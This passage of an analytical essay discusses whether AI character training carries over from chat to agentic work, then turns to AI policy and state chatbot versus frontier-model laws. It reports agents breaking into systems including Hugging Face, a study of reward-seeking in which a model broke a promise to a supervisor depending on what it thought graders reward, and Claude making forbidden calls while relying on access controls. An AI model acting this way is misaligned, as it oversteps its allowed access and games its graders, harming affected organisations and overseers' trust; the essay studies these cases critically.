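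Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The company then searched 481 million records and found no more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By September it was most concerned about Mythos 5's reckless behaviour, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

The research model that stopped was the newest of the three in the July report. Anthropic thinks this may mean that more advanced models respond better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The essay on split personas offers a more pessimistic guess, that the newest model had been through less reinforcement learning so far and would learn the same excuse with more of it. Anthropic could test this guess by putting later versions of the model in the same situation.

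### Working for the grader

Alternatively, a model might have a single persona that behaves well in chat and badly in code because in both it does what it expects its grader to reward. In chat the grader is often another model that scores responses for honesty and good manners, while in coding it is often a program that checks whether the tests pass.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text suggests that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

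To measure the tendency, they trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then calculated

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader likes it − rate of the style when the grader dislikes it

For example, if the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed only OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero.

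They applied this to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before it had any safety training. The gap grew as reinforcement learning went on, while the model's loyalty to other authorities changed much less. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Late in training, whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finished work, a belief that made little difference early in training.

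The result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, because the researchers changed only the model's beliefs about who wants what. But the model had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how much reward-seeking remains in a finished product.

Reward-seeking explains some of the 2026 incidents better than split personas do. METR found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were interested in how the scorer worked. But the published reasoning for Mythos 5 is mainly about whether the internet was real, which fits split personas better.

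Some behaviour is hard to explain as pleasing a grader. The essay on split personas describes a hypothetical model trained to answer with a single word whenever a prompt contains "banana". This model has learned a habit tied to a trigger, and it seems far-fetched that it pictures a grader with an odd preference about bananas. The writer also suggests that talk about graders may be an excuse, since "the grader would want this" can justify almost anything, but gives this only about a 30% chance.

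A commenter who worked on the reward-seeking research agreed that such excuses are part of the explanation, but pointed out that models also reason about graders when they have nothing to excuse, and that doing so seems to earn them more reward. The commenter added that reward-seeking varies with the setting too, and didn't claim that it explains all bad behaviour. The two explanations may therefore apply to different cases, or even to the same model.

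If models have split personas, researchers can still study character, but they have to study it in coding and security work as well as in chat. If a model mainly seeks rewards, its good character in chat may be an attempt to give graders what it thinks they want. In that case, tests of character would be unreliable whenever the model suspects it is being graded. The commenter was unsure what the persona selection model would have predicted about this, and it is hard to think of a familiar type of person whose main trait is wanting a grading program's approval.

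### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, partly because they compare different things. Cartagena and Teixeira, Gupta and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues tested whether finished models behave as well with tools as in chat. Kutasov and colleagues and Jagadeesh and colleagues changed the training and tested whether behaviour elsewhere improved. For example, training in chat could halve an agent's misconduct and still leave it behaving much worse than the same model does in chat. The email experiment found both effects. Training made the characters far easier to recognise, but they were still far harder to recognise than in chat.

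Refusal also seems to carry over less well than a more general disposition to behave well. A model can learn when to refuse from superficial signs, such as a plain question in a chat window. The best evidence for this is Kutasov and colleagues' comparison, in which examples that only showed the right action had little effect and those that included reasons had a large one. But good reasoning doesn't guarantee good behavior. When Claude made forbidden calls in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, it had usually identified the problem in its reasoning first. In one case it decided to go ahead and rely on the system's access controls to stop the call if necessary.

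Model size explains only part of these results. The bank, email and matched-prompt experiments all used open models that were far from the frontier, so their exact numbers may not apply to the best current systems. But the robot experiment used some of the most advanced models of September 2026, and their refusals fell just as sharply. Greater ability probably helps a model notice that a can might explode, but it also makes the model better at finding reasons why an attack is acceptable.

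The coverage of the training data matters more. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chat without tools, and its good behaviour was unreliable when it worked as an agent. Adding tools to the data helped, even when the tools were useless. Presumably few developers have trained models to refuse while moving a robot's gripper, which would help explain why the models refused so much less often there. So character seems to carry over best to work that resembles the training data, and developers can extend it to more kinds of work by making that data more varied. This is encouraging for office agents but much less so for systems that do something new, since developers can't train models on every future kind of work.

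The largest unknown is what happens when a model is rewarded for behavior that conflicts with its trained character. The successful experiments show that good training carries over to other work when little conflicts with it. The models in the incidents had both safety training and a great deal of reinforcement learning on hard tasks, and some of them behaved recklessly. The incidents don't prove that the rewards caused this, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models were rewarded for.

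A developer could test whether character training carries over by giving it to two copies of a model, then training one on coding tasks where cheating is rewarded and the other on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. If the first copy stayed honest in chat but cheated at unfamiliar coding tasks, this would support the idea of split personas. Changing what each copy believes about its graders, as Højmark and colleagues did, would show how much of the difference came from reward-seeking. If both copies stayed honest in their coding work, the character account would have passed a much harder test than any so far.

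## Whether attention to personas takes attention from other systems

One objection to the interest in personas is that it draws effort away from systems that don't talk to anyone. This objection is serious only if the effort would do more good on those systems.

### When a risk is neglected

An area is neglected when an extra hour or pound spent there would prevent more harm than it would where it is spent now. This test is more useful than the usual one of whether a risk is large and gets little attention, because some large risks are very hard to reduce and some small ones are easy.

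Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that, if nobody did anything, conversational AI would cause 20 units of harm and all other AI would cause 100. Society has 100 units of effort to divide between them. If it spends x units on an area, the harm that remains there is

H × exp(−kx)

Here H is the harm without any effort, and k measures how easily effort reduces it. The next unit of effort prevents about kH × exp(−kx) units of harm. The best split makes this amount equal in both areas, because otherwise society could prevent more harm by moving effort from one to the other.

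Suppose k is 0.05 for conversational harms and 0.01 for the rest. The first unit of effort then prevents about one unit of harm in either area, even though the other systems cause five times as much harm as conversational AI. But returns diminish faster for conversational AI, so the best split gives it about 17% of the effort and the other systems 83%. An equal split would neglect the other systems, because an extra unit of effort would prevent 0.61 units of harm there and only 0.08 in conversational AI.

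If the other systems are as dangerous as before but much harder to make safe, with a k of only 0.002, the best split becomes about 35 to 65. Conversational harms would then be neglected if society spent only 10 units on them, even though they are the smaller risk, because an extra unit of spending would prevent 0.61 units of harm there and 0.17 elsewhere.

So to show that cyber agents are neglected, a critic needs to show both that they could do more harm than companion chatbots and that more work on them would help. More work would plausibly help with today's agents, since the break-ins of 2026 revealed many faults that companies could fix, such as poor network controls. It is less clear that more work would help with the superintelligence that Byrnes predicts, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to stop it being ruthless.

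The calculation also assumes that work on one area does nothing for the other, which is probably false. For example, Kutasov and colleagues made an agent behave better by training its model on conversations about users' ethical dilemmas. If each unit of effort on conversational harms also counted as half a unit on the rest, then with the original values of k, the best share for conversational harms would rise from 17% to about 31%. Work on one area could also set back the other, for example if politicians who had passed a chatbot law felt they had dealt with AI.

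### An experiment on distraction

The best experiments on distraction test a different version of the claim, that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

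Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five headlines about AI, each with a few lines of text. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

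The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
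| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in that experiment also thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

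This is good evidence that frightening stories about the future don't make people stop caring about the present. But critics of persona-focused framings fear the reverse, that familiar harms, such as a teenager's attachment to a chatbot, keep people from noticing stranger ones. The experiments' categories also don't match the critics' categories, since the immediate harms included biased decisions, which a system can make without talking to anyone.

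Ratings have a further weakness as evidence, because a participant can rate every harm as very worrying without giving anything up, whereas a legislature has a limited number of days in session. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says the findings count against a simple theory of distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. A commentary on the study, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, treats the question as settled and recommends presuming that claims of distraction are false, though it accepts that distraction happens. This presumption seems reasonable as a guess about public opinion, but the experiments can't support it as a claim about governments.

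Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether attention to personas takes attention from other systems. They could show some people a story about a harmful chatbot and others a story about an agent that broke into a company, then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget between the two problems. The review suggests that human-like descriptions of AI may make speculative agents easier to imagine, though it says this needs more research. If they do, thinking about personas could make people more worried about rogue agents, which might surprise critics.

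### Counting bills and laws

Bills give some idea of how politicians spend their time. In the United States, most bills on AI come from the states, since Congress has done little to regulate it.

MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI bills in 2025. Of these, 320 concerned deepfakes (fake images and recordings) and 33 offered broad consumer protection. Only 12, in nine states, were what MultiState calls AI safety bills, which regulate the developers of the most powerful, or "frontier", models. So at that point legislators were considering many AI issues besides frontier models, and deepfakes were the largest of these.

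Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that chatbots became the most active area of state AI legislation in 2026. The table combines his figures with others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) gives the number of states with chatbot laws in 2025, and IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* names the six states with new frontier bills. The final row uses Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) for chatbots and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) for frontier models.

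| | Chatbots | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| States that enacted laws in 2025 | 5 | 2 |
| Bills introduced in 2026, first half | More than 100 | Bills in at least 6 states |
| Laws enacted in 2026, first half | 14 | None, though one had passed in Illinois and awaited signature |
| States with laws by autumn 2026 | 12 (companion chatbots only) | 3 |

Later in the year, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), kept by Justine Gluck and Rafal Fryc, listed nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

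State legislators clearly gave chatbots more attention than frontier models in 2026. But bill counts are a poor measure of how much attention each kind of system gets, partly because they depend heavily on definitions. For 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies' use or development of AI, about a fifth of MultiState's total. Gluck and Fryc's tracker excludes bills that affect chatbots only indirectly.

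Counting laws also gives weak and strong ones equal weight. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies had a large part in writing many of the chatbot bills, and that some of the resulting laws exempt most popular chatbots. Brennen notes that most of the new laws build on those of California and New York, and adapting a law takes much less work than writing one. By contrast, a single California law on frontier AI can affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which are all based there.

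More importantly for critics, many laws on non-conversational systems don't appear in either column. In the first half of 2026, states enacted at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI. Patients may never converse with the software that rejects their claims. States including Connecticut and Nebraska also limited AI-enabled dynamic pricing. California's No Robo Bosses Act requires a human to be involved when employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, according to the law firm Blank Rome's newsletter, *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026).

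Governments can also act without passing a law, and a tally of state bills doesn't count those actions. Blank Rome reported in November that Virginia's governor had ordered officials to plan for AI-related cyberattacks, protect infrastructure against them, and prepare for AI that builds its own successors. Brennen says that the Trump administration, which opposes state frontier laws, has itself restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national-security grounds.

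### Other reasons for the gap

Even a perfect count wouldn't show that chatbots caused the lack of frontier laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome, but the order said the federal government should leave child safety laws alone. That gave state legislators who wanted to do something about AI a good reason to choose chatbot bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier models. Brennen thinks the order may have influenced what states did, but he expects child safety would have attracted a lot of attention anyway.

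If he is right about the order, chatbots partly filled a gap that federal pressure had created. Someone who wants more frontier laws would then do better to oppose that pressure than to complain about research on companions.

Attention to chatbots is unlikely to be the main reason Colorado weakened its law against discrimination by algorithms. The law, enacted in 2024, was broad and could apply to software for screening job applicants. In 2026 legislators greatly reduced its scope and also enacted a chatbot law. But the retreat had started before the wave of chatbot bills, when legislators delayed the older law in 2025, and Brennen describes a near-total collapse of laws like it across the country.

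### California's two laws

Attention to chatbots does not seem to have crowded out other concerns in California, which is a good place to look for such an effect. In 2025 the state's legislature passed both SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 53, on frontier models, and the governor signed both. Different senators led the two bills, Steve Padilla for SB 243 and Scott Wiener for SB 53, so work on one probably took little time from the other.

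The laws differ in almost everything else.

| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Companion chatbots | Models above a threshold of computing power |
| Main concern | Suicide and self-harm, and risks to minors | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| What the public can see | Data on how operators deal with suicidal users | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
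| Consequences of a violation | Injured people can sue | Civil penalty of up to $1 million |

The definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) covers harm from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. It does not require the model to talk to anyone, so it can apply to an agent that works overnight with no human reader.

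It also covers models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. The summaries are confidential, and according to another analysis for the Legislature, legislators had removed the assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. State officials can use the summaries to check whether companies examine these systems carefully, but the public can't.

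The thresholds also leave gaps. No injuries have been reported from the break-in at Hugging Face, so harm on that scale would probably fall well short of a catastrophe under SB 53. A single suicide could not reach the law's threshold for deaths, however much a chatbot contributed to it, which is one reason to have SB 243 too.

Small optimisers that don't use language fall outside both laws. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied had no conversational interface and needed very little computing power. A simple program that balances a power grid would fall outside both laws for the same reasons. The critics' complaint is strongest for programs like these, although grid operators must also follow safety rules unrelated to AI, which a count of AI laws would leave out.

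### Research and testing

Shallow Review's *Character training and persona steering*, part of a survey of work on AI safety, lists 13 papers and posts. Without comparable totals for work on cyber agents or infrastructure, that number can't show what share of research goes to personas.

The list shows how hard it would be to assign each paper to one side. One paper on it, by Tan and colleagues, tests inoculation prompting on insecure code and reward hacking, and a developer might use that research to make a coding agent safer. Another, on evaluating human-like behaviour over several turns of conversation, is much more clearly about chatbots. Counting both as attention to personas would overstate how much work is useful only for chat.

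AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all tested agents' hacking abilities extensively, which suggests that safety researchers don't attend only to conversation. The number of tests is a poor measure of effort, though, because a computer can repeat a test thousands of times, while clinicians may need weeks to judge a much smaller set of conversations. The tests also involved language-model agents, so they don't show how much work goes into testing optimisers that don't use language.

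Spending data would be better evidence, since a foundation can't spend the same grant twice. The most useful figures would show whether spending on agents and infrastructure grew more slowly after spending on chatbots rose. Even then, a researcher would need to check whether the same funders paid for both.

### Chatbots as a first step towards wider rules

Defenders of work on chatbots can also argue that it helps address the dangers of other systems. Most people never see an AI agent attack a network, but many have children who use chatbots. When a chatbot harms someone, the public learns that AI companies can release dangerous products. Politicians pass rules and officials gain experience enforcing them, which makes it easier to extend audits or incident reports to systems that don't chat.

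Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms, including damage to relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Their nearer harms also include lost jobs, so personas are not the only way to get people's attention. Some of the researchers work for campaigning organisations. A message that makes people worry about chatbots also won't necessarily make them support rules for cyber agents.

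Individual cases can bring politicians and families together. NPR reports that Cynthia Montoya approached Colorado lawmakers about making chatbots safer after her 13-year-old daughter, who had used Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide. NPR also counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots. Chatbot legislation appeals to both parties. Democrats introduced 53% of the chatbot bills that the Future of Privacy Forum tracked, and Republicans introduced 46%. By contrast, laws on frontier AI have so far come from states controlled by Democrats.

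Rules for chatbots have also become more like rules for frontier models. California's 2025 law relied mainly on warnings, crisis procedures and reports, but its 2026 law requires companies that let children use their companion chatbots to assess risks and pay for independent audits. The frontier-model bill that Illinois passed also requires yearly third-party audits. Auditors and regulators could apply some of what they learn from one kind of audit to the other, though checking how a chatbot treats children takes different skills from checking whether an agent can escape a test environment.

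The order in which states acted gives less support. Two of the 12 states with companion chatbot laws, California and New York, also have frontier laws, compared with one of the other 38, Illinois. California and New York may simply be more willing to regulate technology of every kind. California's legislature also passed a frontier bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, before it acted on companion chatbots.

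A state that starts by regulating chatbots could go little further, as Connecticut illustrates. Its legislators enacted a chatbot law in 2026 and took only whistleblower protection from other states' frontier laws. They did not require frontier developers to assess risks, report critical incidents or undergo audits. But most of the chatbot laws are less than a year old, so it is too early to say whether other states will go further.

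NPR's reporting suggests a more cynical possibility, that a company may support a weak chatbot law because it makes a stronger one seem unnecessary. If so, public concern about personas could protect companies from regulation. But this would be a reason to write better chatbot laws, and companies could use a weak law on frontier AI in the same way.

In recent politics, the influence of worries about chatbots is hard to separate from that of other worries. New York's governor signed new restrictions on companion chatbots in October 2026 amid growing warnings about existential risk, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). Fear of a catastrophe may have helped pass the law, which is the reverse of what the argument predicts.

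After the November elections, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question, as described there, combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have cared mainly about electricity bills. A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives also formed an AI safety caucus that plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a frontier bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement. These plans look more like a response to the incidents with agents in the summer of 2026 than to anything a companion chatbot did.
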